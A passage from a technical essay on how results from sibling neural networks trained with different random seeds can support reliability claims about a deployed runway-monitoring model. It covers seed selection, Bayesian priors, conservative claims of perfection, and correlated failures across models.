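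A developer who picks the best seed before the other settings are final may not end up with the best model, even if that seed's lead was real. When Dufour and colleagues tuned a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the requested image class, 8 of the 25 seeds moved at least five places in the ranking.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing a seed improves small detectors that use a language model's internal activity to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss (a weighted error rate), and tested it on deliberately different data. Choosing the seed this way reduced test loss by an average of 0.008 across designs compared with the median seed, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Switching from a simple linear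 design to the best design reduced test loss by 0.039.

The runway network resembles Jordan's image classifiers more than an image generator, so its siblings may differ little on approaches like those in the training data. Larger differences are more likely at unfamiliar airports or in unusual weather. The developer can check for them by correlating the siblings' results on two separate sets of demands. With only twenty siblings, though, the correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

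### Tuning the seed

Researchers disagree about whether to choose a seed by its score. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) divides the uses of seeds into safe and risky ones and counts both kinds in 85 papers on language processing.

| Use of seeds | Bethard's view | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training with several seeds and keeping the best model | Safe | 12 |
| Combining models from several seeds into one system | Safe | 13 |
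| Measuring how sensitive training is to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Using one fixed seed so that others can repeat the result | Risky | 24 |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

Bethard treats the seed as a setting to tune like any other, because it affects the result and a researcher who does not tune it will underestimate what a network design can do. Using a single fixed seed leads to the same underestimate and does not guarantee the same result on another run. Comparing methods by varying only the seed is risky because it covers "a small biased slice" of the models that each design could produce if the other settings also varied.

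Le and Cao reject tuning the seed as unsound, and *Information Structure in Mappings* advises against it even though some of its seeds were consistently better. It recommends using the same seeds for every model, which makes comparisons fair. With most settings, such as the learning rate, a value that works well is evidence that nearby values will too, but this isn't true of seeds.

Jordan's results settle part of this dispute. Tuning the seed made sense for the larger BERT, where the differences between seeds were real, but was close to useless for the smaller one. Much of the remaining disagreement is about comparing methods fairly, which an assessor of one product does not need to do. The runway developer may reasonably field the best of twenty models, provided that its performance is then measured on fresh demands. Bethard considers this a safe way to find a good model, but that does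 not make the winning score an unbiased estimate.

A developer who always trains twenty models and keeps the best could treat that whole routine as the training procedure. The fielded model's siblings would then be the best models from other batches of twenty, and producing twenty siblings would take 400 training runs. Kramár and colleagues approximated this with fewer training runs by repeatedly drawing batches from the seeds they had already trained. They selected the model with the lowest validation loss in each batch and recorded how the selected models' test losses varied.

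### Checking whether a model is typical

When the records are incomplete, an assessor can compare the fielded model's behaviour with that of its siblings. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of whether one model is representative of its training procedure. The test uses the *logit gap*, which is the network's raw score for one class, such as "occupied", minus its raw score for the other, such as "empty". The sign of the gap determines the network's answer, and its size reflects the network's confidence.

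1. Run each sibling on a sample of test inputs. For every value t, record the share of inputs with a logit gap of at most t, which gives a curve rising from 0 to 1.
2. Average the siblings' curves to obtain the *reference function*.
3. Plot the same curve for the model in question on another sample, and find the largest vertical distance between it and the reference function.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, reduce the weight of some inputs, up to a total fraction α, so as to bring the two curves as close together as possible.
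5. Find the smallest α that brings the distance within the threshold. Repeat with redrawn inputs and average the results to obtain the *trimming level*.

Without the trimming, this would be close to a classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tends to reject models over trivial differences when the sample is large.

Banerjee and colleagues tried the method on small networks that sorted CIFAR-10 images into two groups. They used 100 models for the reference function and examined another 100. Of the models examined, those with a trimming level of 0.05 or less had accuracies between 90.4% and 91.8%, while the least accurate scored 88.5%. But a model with accuracy in that range could still have a high trimming level. Two models with accuracies of 91.1% and 91.2% had trimming levels of 0.002 and 0.201, and the second disagreed with the other models more often.

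They recommend exploring at least 30 seeds. All combinations of 30 models had a trimming level of 0.05 or less, compared with 77% of combinations of three. The assessor's report on 20 siblings falls slightly short of that recommendation, although 99.4% of combinations of 20 also met the 0.05 threshold.

A low trimming level is some evidence that the fielded weights came from the procedure in the report. A high level would be a reason to check for a wrong file, changed settings or a faulty conversion, though an unusually good model could also have a high level. A low level does not show that the developer chose the model at random, because the luckiest of twenty equally good siblings would normally have a low level too.

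Passing also does not show that the model is safe. The calculation does not use the correct answers, so if every sibling misses aircraft in snow, a model with the same fault still counts as representative. Each curve pools all the inputs, so two models can have identical curves and fail on different approaches.

The test is also too coarse for the runway limit. A trimming level of 0.05 can discount 5% of the inputs, fifty times the permitted miss rate of 0.1%. Even with no trimming, the threshold is about 0.036 for two samples of 4,000 inputs and the 1% false-alarm rate that Banerjee and colleagues used. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would take about 5.3 million inputs in each sample, far more than a direct test of the fielded model needs.

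## Calculating what sibling results add

If the records show that the fielded model is exchangeable with its twenty siblings, their results count as evidence about it, but the assessor still has to work out how strong that evidence is. Counting how many siblings pass needs few assumptions and supports a modest conclusion. Modelling the spread between siblings can support a much stronger conclusion, but it can also weaken the case for the fielded model.

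### Counting the siblings that pass

A sibling passes if its failure probability is within the limit. The zero-failure bound applies to models as it does to demands, so if all 20 of 20 siblings pass, an assessor can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the models the procedure produces would pass.

| Siblings, all passing | Share of models that would pass, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% |
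| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

A single failure among the twenty lowers the 86% to 78%.

The remaining 14% is the largest share of failing models that is still reasonably plausible after twenty passes, not the chance that the fielded model fails. An assessor who initially thought every share of passing models equally likely would now give the fielded model a 21 in 22 chance of passing, or about 95%.

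Ranking gives a similar figure without any limit, since a fielded model that is exchangeable with its siblings has only a 1 in 21 chance of being the worst of the group. But ranks don't show how far apart the models are, so if the fielded model is the worst, it could be slightly worse than the worst sibling or a hundred times worse.

Both arguments assume that the assessor knows each sibling's true failure probability, but in practice the assessor has only a test result. Suppose each sibling must complete 2,995 demands without a failure. If twenty siblings pass, at least 86% of models would pass the same test. A model over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, so at least 85% of models must be within the limit. The uncertainty in the test results therefore lowers the figure only slightly. Twenty passes are hard to get, however, because even a 50% chance that all twenty siblings pass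 would require each to have a failure probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, far below the required limit.

### Turning the spread into a number of demands

A *beta-binomial* calculation uses each sibling's distance from the limit, which counting passes leaves out, by assuming a shape for the seed distribution.

1. Describe the seed distribution by a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its height at failure probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b set the shape.
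2. Choose a and b to match the siblings. A beta distribution has mean m = a/(a + b) and variance s² = m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1, and a is m times that total. Here s is the true standard deviation between seeds, after subtracting test noise.
3. Test the fielded model on n demands and count r misses. A model with failure probability p produces that result with a chance proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r).
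4. Multiply the two expressions, as Bayes' theorem requires. The product is another beta distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + n − r in place of b.

The fielded model's expected failure probability is now (a + r)/(a + b + n). The sibling results have the same effect as a + b extra demands on the fielded model, of which it missed a. The distribution from step 2 describes the assessor's opinion before the fielded model's own test and is called the *prior*.

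Sibling results are worth a + b demands, which is roughly the number needed to shrink the test noise in one model's score to the size of the true spread between models. If training gives nearly the same failure probability every time, that number is very large. The true error rates of Jordan's longest-trained CIFAR-10 networks hardly varied, so the siblings are worth about 480,000 test images. Testing one of those networks on the usual 10,000 images would barely change the estimate of its error.

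At the other extreme, scores for the language-model fine-tuning in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* varied between runs by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. If that ratio refers to standard deviations, sibling results provide only as much evidence as about 250 test questions, and the fielded model's own 1,000 answers are much better evidence.

### Case A: siblings that weaken the claim

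Suppose the siblings have an average failure probability of 0.2%, twice the runway limit, with a true standard deviation of 0.1%. Then a + b is 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.001² − 1 = 1,995, and a is about 4. The sibling results carry the same weight as 1,995 demands with four misses. Before it is tested, the fielded model has about a 14% chance of meeting the limit.

The fielded model then completes 3,000 demands without a miss. Adding the siblings' contribution gives about four misses in 4,995 demands, and the chance that the model meets the limit rises to about 74%.

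Without the siblings, the same test would have given 95% confidence. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives almost exactly the same figure as a probability. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses this prior to estimate failure probabilities from test counts. The prior has a = b = 1, so it counts as only two demands, one of them a miss. Replacing it with the siblings' results lowers the probability from 95% to 74%, and the fielded model would need about 5,750 clean demands to get back to 95%.

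A variance report can count against the product, which the developer who submits it may not expect. If an assessor knows that most models from this procedure fail the requirement, they have good reason to want a longer test before accepting that this one is an exception.

The clean record is also suspicious, because a model drawn from this seed distribution has only about a 2.6% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a miss. This model may have been lucky, or it may be one of the better seeds. But it may also not be exchangeable with its siblings, or its demands may have been easier than theirs. In either of these last two cases, the 74% would no longer apply. The assessor should not then go back to 95%, because selection for a high score or an easier test would make the clean record unreliable too.

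### Case B: siblings that strengthen the claim

Suppose the siblings average 0.02%, with a true standard deviation of 0.01%. Their results then count as 19,995 demands with four misses. After 3,000 clean demands, the 95% upper bound on the fielded model's failure probability is about 3.4 in 10,000. Without the sibling results, the same test would give a bound of 10 in 10,000, and reaching 3.4 would take nearly 8,900 clean demands. The sibling results therefore replace about 5,900 clean demands, not 19,995, because they include misses.

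However, measuring such a small spread takes a lot of testing. If each sibling runs only 3,000 demands, it will miss 0.6 of them on average. Test noise alone gives the miss counts a variance of 0.6, and the real differences between siblings raise it only to about 0.69. Twenty siblings are too few to detect so small an increase. At 20,000 demands each, the average is four misses and the real differences double the variance, from 4 to 8. Even then, the estimate of s could easily be anywhere between zero and about 0.017%.

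By that stage the developer has 20,000 labelled demands and can run the fielded model on them too. If the model misses four, its own 95% bound is 4.6 in 10,000, and adding the sibling results lowers this only to 3.3 in 10,000. If it misses none, its own bound is 1.5 in 10,000, and adding the sibling results raises this to 1.9 in 10,000 because they pull the estimate towards the siblings' average.

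This catch applies beyond the numbers in case B. Sibling results add about as much evidence as testing the fielded model on n demands, where n is the number each sibling must run before the real spread between siblings is as large as the test noise. When the fielded model can run the same demands as the siblings, doing so usually adds more evidence than the siblings' results do.

### Varying the assumptions

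Both cases treat m and s as known, although twenty siblings give only estimates of them. The table shows how the conclusions change when the fielded model has completed 3,000 clean demands.

| Mean m | True spread s | Siblings' worth in demands | Chance of so clean a record | Chance of meeting the 0.1% limit | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 7,983 | 0.6% | 9% | 21 |
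| 0.2% (case A) | 0.1% | 1,995 | 2.6% | 74% | 15.5 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 498 | 14% | 97% | 8.5 |
| 0.02% | 0.005% | 79,983 | 55% | Over 99.9% | 2.8 |
| 0.02% (case B) | 0.01% | 19,995 | 57% | Over 99.9% | 3.4 |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 4,998 | 62% | Over 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 0.04% | 0.02% | 9,995 | 35% | 99.9% | 6.0 |

The result in case A depends heavily on the spread, s. Halving s lowers the chance of meeting the limit to 9%, because hardly any models are then good enough, and doubling it raises the chance to 97%. An assessor unsure which of the three spreads is right could start by weighting them equally. The clean record would then shift most of the weight to the widest spread, under which such a record is most likely, and the overall chance would be about 90%. The bound in case B is much less sensitive to s, but it nearly doubles if both m and s are doubled.

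Statisticians can treat m and s as uncertain by giving them priors of their own, which makes the model *hierarchical*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a model to combine results from related subdomains. It gives a beta distribution to their average reliability and a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, to the quantity corresponding to a + b here. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar model to benchmark scores and notes that the answer has no closed formula, so an assessor using such a model needs numerical methods.

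The result depends on the beta shape, however much computing is done. In case B, the formula gives the untested fielded model about a 3 in a million chance of exceeding the limit, whereas the count of twenty passes alone could not rule out that 14% of models exceed it. The difference comes almost entirely from the assumption that the curve continues smoothly beyond the worst sibling, where there are no data.

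The fielded model's own test protects well against the rare ruined models that such a curve leaves out. A model that misses 1% of demands has practically no chance of completing 3,000 without a miss. Models slightly over the limit are harder to exclude. Suppose 14% of models are just over the limit and the rest have a failure probability of 2 in 10,000. A test without a miss then reduces the chance that the fielded model is over the limit from 14% to about 1.5%. But if the rest are only just inside the limit, they are about as likely to pass as the models just over it, and the chance stays at about 14%.

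The estimate of m may also be less certain than it looks. In case B, twenty siblings with 20,000 demands each would record about 80 misses, but if they all ran the same demands and tended to miss the same ones, those misses could come from only a handful of difficult approaches.

### Evidence from earlier products

A company that has built several reliable systems often argues that its next one will be reliable too. Littlewood and Wright (1995), at City University in London, addressed this closely related problem in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* by calculating how strongly the earlier systems support that conclusion.

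Littlewood and Wright call products similar if an assessor, asked before any testing which would be the most reliable, would have no preference. Similar products can still differ in reliability, because each has its own failure probability, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each product's failures are independent from one demand to the next. Littlewood and Wright use a beta distribution for the failure probabilities, but do not assume that the assessor knows its parameters, a and b. In one example, the assessor gives equal weight to every a between 0 and 1 and every b between 1 and 2.

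Three earlier products have each completed 10 million demands without a failure. With that prior, the chance that a new product will survive its next 10 million demands is as follows.

| Evidence | Chance of surviving the next 10 million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| The three earlier products' clean records | 75% |
| 10 million clean demands on the new product itself | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

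Littlewood and Wright conclude that experience with earlier products improves confidence in a new one "only modestly", even when that experience is perfect. A combined 30 million failure-free demands on three earlier products add less confidence than 10 million on the new product itself. They still consider the earlier records useful, because adding them to the new product's own record cuts the chance of failure from 4% to 1%, and developers can usually get these records at little or no cost.

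The 96% is much higher than the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini derived for a program surviving as long again as it already has, because the priors differ. Values of a below 1 put a lot of weight on products that almost never fail, and a long record without failures makes those products the most likely explanation.

Other priors gave very different results. When Littlewood and Wright fixed *a* near 0.01 and *b* near 10, the chance of survival was 87% with or without the earlier products, because an assessor who already knows the distribution learns nothing from further examples of it. When they assumed that the average failure probability was at most one in 10 million, the chance was 99.97% before any evidence. They suggest using the calculation to restrain optimistic experts, who would have to defend the prior behind their conclusion.

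The 75% barely changed across most of their other priors. Littlewood and Wright conjectured that, after k − 1 products have each survived a very large number of demands, the chance that the next will survive as many demands approaches (k − 1)/k. For three earlier products this is 3/4. For twenty siblings it would be 20/21, or 95%, which matches the ranking argument's figure and is close to the 96% from a product's own record. So the result is modest partly because companies have few earlier products. A developer can train far more siblings, though each would still need the long clean record.

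They also warn against summarising reliability by the average failure probability. When the new product's own clean record was taken into account, one prior gave an average of 4% and a 96% chance of surviving another 10 million demands. Another gave an average of 0.05% but only a 94% chance of survival. A small chance that the product is very bad raises the average a lot but lowers the chance of survival only slightly. An assessor should therefore choose the measure that matches the requirement before comparing results.

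#### Dividing the tests between products

Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from Other Products*, also considered how best to divide a fixed number of demands between two earlier products. They assumed that each product either never fails or fails with a known probability π, and that the assessor has a beta prior for the share that never fail. Suppose there are enough demands in total for a faulty product to fail about twice. If the assessor expects more than about 27% of products to be free of failures, an equal split gives the most support to the next product. If the assessor expects fewer than about 12%, it is better to give all the demands to one product. In between, the best division depends on the exact shape of the prior.

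The runway developer can often avoid this choice because every sibling can process the same recorded images. The choice matters when each test uses up something scarce, such as flying time.

The same mathematics applies to a single product used in several environments. The runway developer could use the fielded model's results at twenty airports to predict its performance at a twenty-first, if the assessor has no reason to expect the new airport to be harder or easier than the others. This may be a better use of the method than comparing seeds, because all the evidence comes from the fielded model.

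### Conservative claims of perfection

Most of these results depend on a prior that few experts could justify in detail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, ask experts for only a few numbers and then use the least favourable prior consistent with them. The resulting claim is conservative as long as the model's other assumptions hold.

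They studied the chance that a program is "perfect", which Littlewood and Rushby define as never failing. As in the earlier City University work, they assume that failure probabilities are independent draws from one distribution and that each product's demands fail independently. In the simplest version, a product is either perfect or fails with a known probability. The expert has a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the process's products are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. Every earlier product has a clean record. Their formula gives these values for the remaining doubt about the 90% claim.

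| Earlier products | Clean demands each | Doubt if imperfect products fail once in 1,000 demands | Doubt if they fail once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% | 4.96% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that adding products helps more than adding demands. This is true in the middle column, where 10,000 demands are enough to expose almost any imperfect product. In the last column, longer tests help more, because an imperfect product would usually get through 10,000 demands without failing. Adding forty more products tested that briefly achieves almost nothing, while lengthening the tests reduces the doubt to 2.9%. The runway developer faces the same problem when siblings rarely miss anything, since training more of them helps little if their tests are too short to distinguish good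 models from bad.

The expert also has to supply enough information. If the expert gives only the 5% doubt about the 90% claim, the doubt stays at 5% however many products have clean records. The least favourable prior then allows only processes that produce nearly the same share of perfect products, so the evidence cannot favour one over another.

A more realistic version lets imperfect products have any failure probability. It also needs the expert's opinion about R, the chance that a randomly chosen product is imperfect but still passes the test. If the expert gives one number about the share of perfect products and one about R, ten clean records can raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. The doubt can rise because clean records count against processes that make unreliable products. In the least favourable prior, the process that makes no unreliable products also makes slightly fewer than 90%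 perfect ones. Its other products are imperfect but reliable enough to pass, so clean records make this process more likely.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this in some cases by asking for two numbers about the share of perfect products, one number about R, and a firm upper limit on R. With a limit of 0.0095, ten clean products reduce the doubt from 5% to 2.1%, and fifty reduce it to 0.05%, but with a limit of 0.0999, ten clean products raise it to 5.2%.

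They suggest that a regulator and a licensee could negotiate over these inputs instead of arguing about the final claim, so that both would at least know which number they disagreed about. In one example with fifty products, the licensee's inputs give a doubt of 0.05% and the regulator's more cautious ones give 0.12%. If the regulator raises its upper limit on R to 0.098, its doubt rises to 11%.

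Zhao and colleagues doubt that many companies could supply fifty similar products, but a developer can easily train fifty siblings of a small network. Siblings also meet the similarity requirement unusually well, because they differ only in the seed. This closely matches Zhao and colleagues' most convincing example, a product line that one team develops using identical methods, so that only accidental events differ between products.

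Perfection, however, is the wrong target for a camera network, which will almost certainly miss a vehicle eventually. An assessor could replace "perfect" with "within the limit", but the figures in the table would no longer apply, because models within the limit can also miss demands during a test. It would still be true that if the assessor assumes very little about the seed distribution in advance, even excellent sibling results may justify only weak claims about the fielded model.

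### Tests that the fielded model cannot repeat

Earlier products have been in service, so their records include real demands that the new product has never faced. Siblings usually lack such records. The runway siblings, for example, have only processed images that the developer already holds. The fielded model can process those images too, and the assessor should ask for this kind of direct test wherever it is possible.

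Sibling results are more valuable when a test cannot be replayed. If the network's warning makes the autopilot break off an approach, the warning changes what the camera records next, so a recording made with one model does not show what would have happened with another. Each model then needs its own trials. Replay is also impossible if the developer has lost access to the test site, or has kept the results of a trial but not the images.

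Suppose twenty siblings each flew 400 staged approaches on small drones during development. After subtracting the test noise, the developer estimates that the siblings' failure probabilities average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, which makes their results worth 395 approaches. The developer has time to fly only 50 approaches with the fielded model, and it misses none. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 5.8% from those 50 approaches alone and 1.7% when the sibling results are included.

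That is a substantial improvement, and the developer could not have obtained it by running more images through the fielded model. But the siblings' results alone would have given a bound of 1.9%, so the claim depends almost entirely on those results and on exchangeability. The 50 flights are too few to show whether the fielded model is somewhat worse than its siblings, because a model that failed on 3% of approaches would still have about a 22% chance of completing all 50.

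## Whether sibling models fail on the same inputs

Two siblings that each miss 8 occupied runways in 10,000 could both miss the same 8, or they could miss 16 different ones between them. The calculations so far have used only failure rates, and their means and standard deviations do not distinguish these cases well. But the developer's test records also list which approaches each sibling failed on, and the fielded model may fail on some of them too.

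### Underspecification

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such models can behave very differently in other conditions. For example, a runway network might recognise aircraft by their outline, shadow or contrast with the tarmac. If all three work equally well on the training images, nothing in the procedure favours the one that also works in haze, and the seed may determine which one the network learns.

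D'Amour and colleagues used *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover by using altered or unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on the ordinary validation images and on heavily degraded versions of those images.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
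|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so sampling error would explain a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points in accuracy on the pixelated versions. Models trained from different seeds therefore differ in how well they handle pixelation. Accuracy on ordinary images was little help in identifying the better models, because its correlation with accuracy on each kind of degraded image was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

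In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights of the fine-tuning stage. They then tested the models on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, even after allowing for the smaller sample of 287 images against 3,712 (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth. Ten models are modest evidence, but the runway developer could easily face a new camera too.

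Some failures in new conditions come from misleading training data rather than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they suspected. Siblings trained on such data would probably share the fault, since relying on the wrong clue improves their training results. Where different clues fit the data equally well, siblings can have different faults. Le and Cao's digit-reading networks, for example, had similar accuracy but very different provable robustness. Because siblings can differ, D'Amour and colleagues treat stress-test results as "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures or learning algorithms", a checkpoint being a saved set of weights. Even if a sibling copes well with haze, the assessor still needs to see the fielded model tested in haze.

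### How many failures siblings share

On ordinary test data, siblings often fail on the same items. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They recorded how often two models gave the same answer and how often both were right. When a task has two possible answers, subtracting the second figure from the first gives how often both were wrong. Dividing that by the average error rate gives the chance that a second model fails where the first has failed.

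| Task | Average error rate | Both models wrong | Chance that the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.5% | 3.9% | 71% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 15.0% | 12.3% | 83% |
| MultiRC (is an answer about a passage correct?) | 21.0% | 9.1% | 43% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 26.8% | 10.6% | 40% |

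In every row, the last figure is higher than the average error rate, so a model is more likely to fail on an input if another model failed on it. The overlap is smaller for MultiRC and COPA, where the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was more than 12 points. A few badly trained models probably failed on many items that the others got right.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* gives results for individual test items. Its models choose which of three statements about a photograph is true. Three siblings trained on 2,000 examples made 39, 39 and 41 mistakes on 1,000 items. All three failed on the same 27 items. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on the same item less than once in ten such tests, on average. The two siblings with 39 mistakes gave different answers on 17 items, so at least 31 of their mistakes were on the same items.

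Nine models, from three seeds at each of three training-set sizes, all failed on the same 18 items. One item was a question about what a kitchen countertop was probably made of. The submitted model chose marble, and the correct answer was quartz. A different seed is unlikely to help with a question like that. But of the 53 items that at least one of the three siblings trained on 2,000 examples got wrong, all three failed on only slightly more than half.

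Sibling models may differ most on rare inputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. The models' predictions converged more slowly and less reliably for infrequent words than for frequent ones. After a period of divergence, larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not.

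How many failures sibling models share also depends on the stage of training at which their seeds differ. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that safety-trained language models built on the same pre-trained network failed on nearly the same prompts, while models pre-trained with different seeds shared noticeably fewer failures. If the runway siblings all start from one downloaded network, their shared failures are a good guide to the fielded model only if that model started from the same network.

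### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately produced programs tend to fail on the same inputs. They studied systems in which several teams each write a program for the same task and the system takes the majority answer. Such a system is very reliable if the programs fail independently, which engineers had been tempted to assume.

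Eckhardt and Lee define θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. For a training procedure, θ(x) is the share of seeds whose models fail on x. Jordan found that 36.2% of networks classified one photograph correctly, so its θ is about 0.64. Averaging θ over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives p, the average failure probability over seeds.

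The chance that two siblings both fail on a random demand follows in three steps.

1. Fix a demand x. Each sibling fails on it with probability θ(x). The developer drew the two seeds independently, so both siblings fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Average over demands to get E[θ²], the chance that both fail on a demand drawn at random.
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and E[θ] is p. Therefore E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

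If sibling models failed independently, the probability that two of them both fail would be p² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for almost every demand. So whenever some demands are harder than others, two siblings fail together with probability greater than p², even though their seeds are independent.

If one sibling fails on a random demand, the fielded model will also fail on it with probability E[θ²]/p, provided that the fielded model is exchangeable with the siblings. This is the figure that an assessor can use most directly. The three invented procedures below all have an average failure probability of 0.001.

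| Demands that can defeat a model | Both of two siblings fail | Chance that a demand that defeats one sibling defeats the fielded model |
|---|---|---|
| All demands, each with chance 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 1% of demands, each with chance 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% of demands, with certainty | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

In the middle row, p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and E[θ²] is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. If one sibling has failed on a demand, the fielded model fails on it with probability 0.1, a hundred times the base rate.

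An assessor could hardly distinguish the first two procedures using a variance report. On 10,000 demands, both average 10 misses per sibling. If a model's misses on different demands are unrelated, the standard deviation is 3.2 for the first procedure and 3.0 for the second. The assessor needs the full grid showing which sibling missed which demand.

In the early trial, for instance, the five siblings had 40 misses between them. Suppose all five missed the same 3 approaches, exactly two missed each of 5 others, and only one missed each of 15 more. For every miss, the assessor counts how many of the other four siblings missed the same approach. The total is 70 out of a possible 160, so the estimated chance that the fielded model misses an approach that a randomly chosen sibling missed is 44%. This estimate is rough because the 3 approaches that all five missed account for 60 of the 70.

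Eckhardt and Lee also distinguished one particular program from the population that θ describes. The fielded model either fails on a given demand x or does not, and θ(x) is only the best guess for someone who has not yet run the model on x.

### Programs written by people

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether human-written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. They worked separately, all using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

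Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. On these figures, the average program failed on about 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs on which another program had failed.

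About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification for the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

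The result comes from one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton later partially replicated it on a different problem and also found that failures were not independent. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) concluded that engineers should normally expect positive correlation between failures. They knew of no simple way to put an upper limit on it, so an assessor has to evaluate the particular pair of programs.

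Neural siblings seem to share a much larger part of their failures than the students' programs did, though the comparison is loose because the neural networks had harder tasks and failed far more often. A larger overlap is plausible because the students shared only the specification, while siblings also share their training images, labels, code and architecture. The overlap limits what a developer can gain by running several siblings together, but it makes their failures more useful as clues to which inputs the fielded model may fail on.

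### Turning sibling failures into tests

The assessor should ask the developer to run the fielded model on every demand that a sibling failed. With recorded images this takes little time, and it replaces an estimate such as 44% with a definite answer. Where the developer cannot replay a test, as with the staged drone flights, the siblings' failures can guide the choice of flights. If several siblings missed dark vehicles at dusk, some of the fielded model's 50 flights should include dark vehicles at dusk.

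A sibling's success on a demand is much weaker evidence about the fielded model than a sibling's failure. In the example where 1% of demands are difficult and each model fails on a difficult demand with chance 0.1, one sibling's failure raises the chance that the fielded model fails on the same demand from 0.001 to 0.1, while one sibling's success lowers it only to 0.0009. Even if all twenty siblings succeed, the chance is still about 0.00012, because there is a 12% chance that all twenty succeed on any given difficult demand. The developer therefore cannot use the siblings' success on a demand as a reason to leave it out of the fielded model's test.

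If the fielded model handles an input that a sibling failed on, the developer should also test it on similar ones. For example, if a sibling missed a white aircraft on a wet runway, the fielded model may have a similar weakness and have got that image right only by a narrow margin. The developer can collect more approaches with pale aircraft and wet tarmac, or alter the brightness and position of the aircraft in the original image.

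These tests must stay separate from the random sample used for the zero-failure bound, because the developer chose them for their difficulty. In the example, a fielded model of average quality, with a failure probability of 0.001, would still fail on about three of every thirty demands that siblings had failed. Neither these failures nor thirty passes would show whether the model is within the limit. The tests are useful because they identify the conditions in which the model fails, so that the assessor can judge how common and how dangerous those conditions are.

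#### What the pattern of failures suggests

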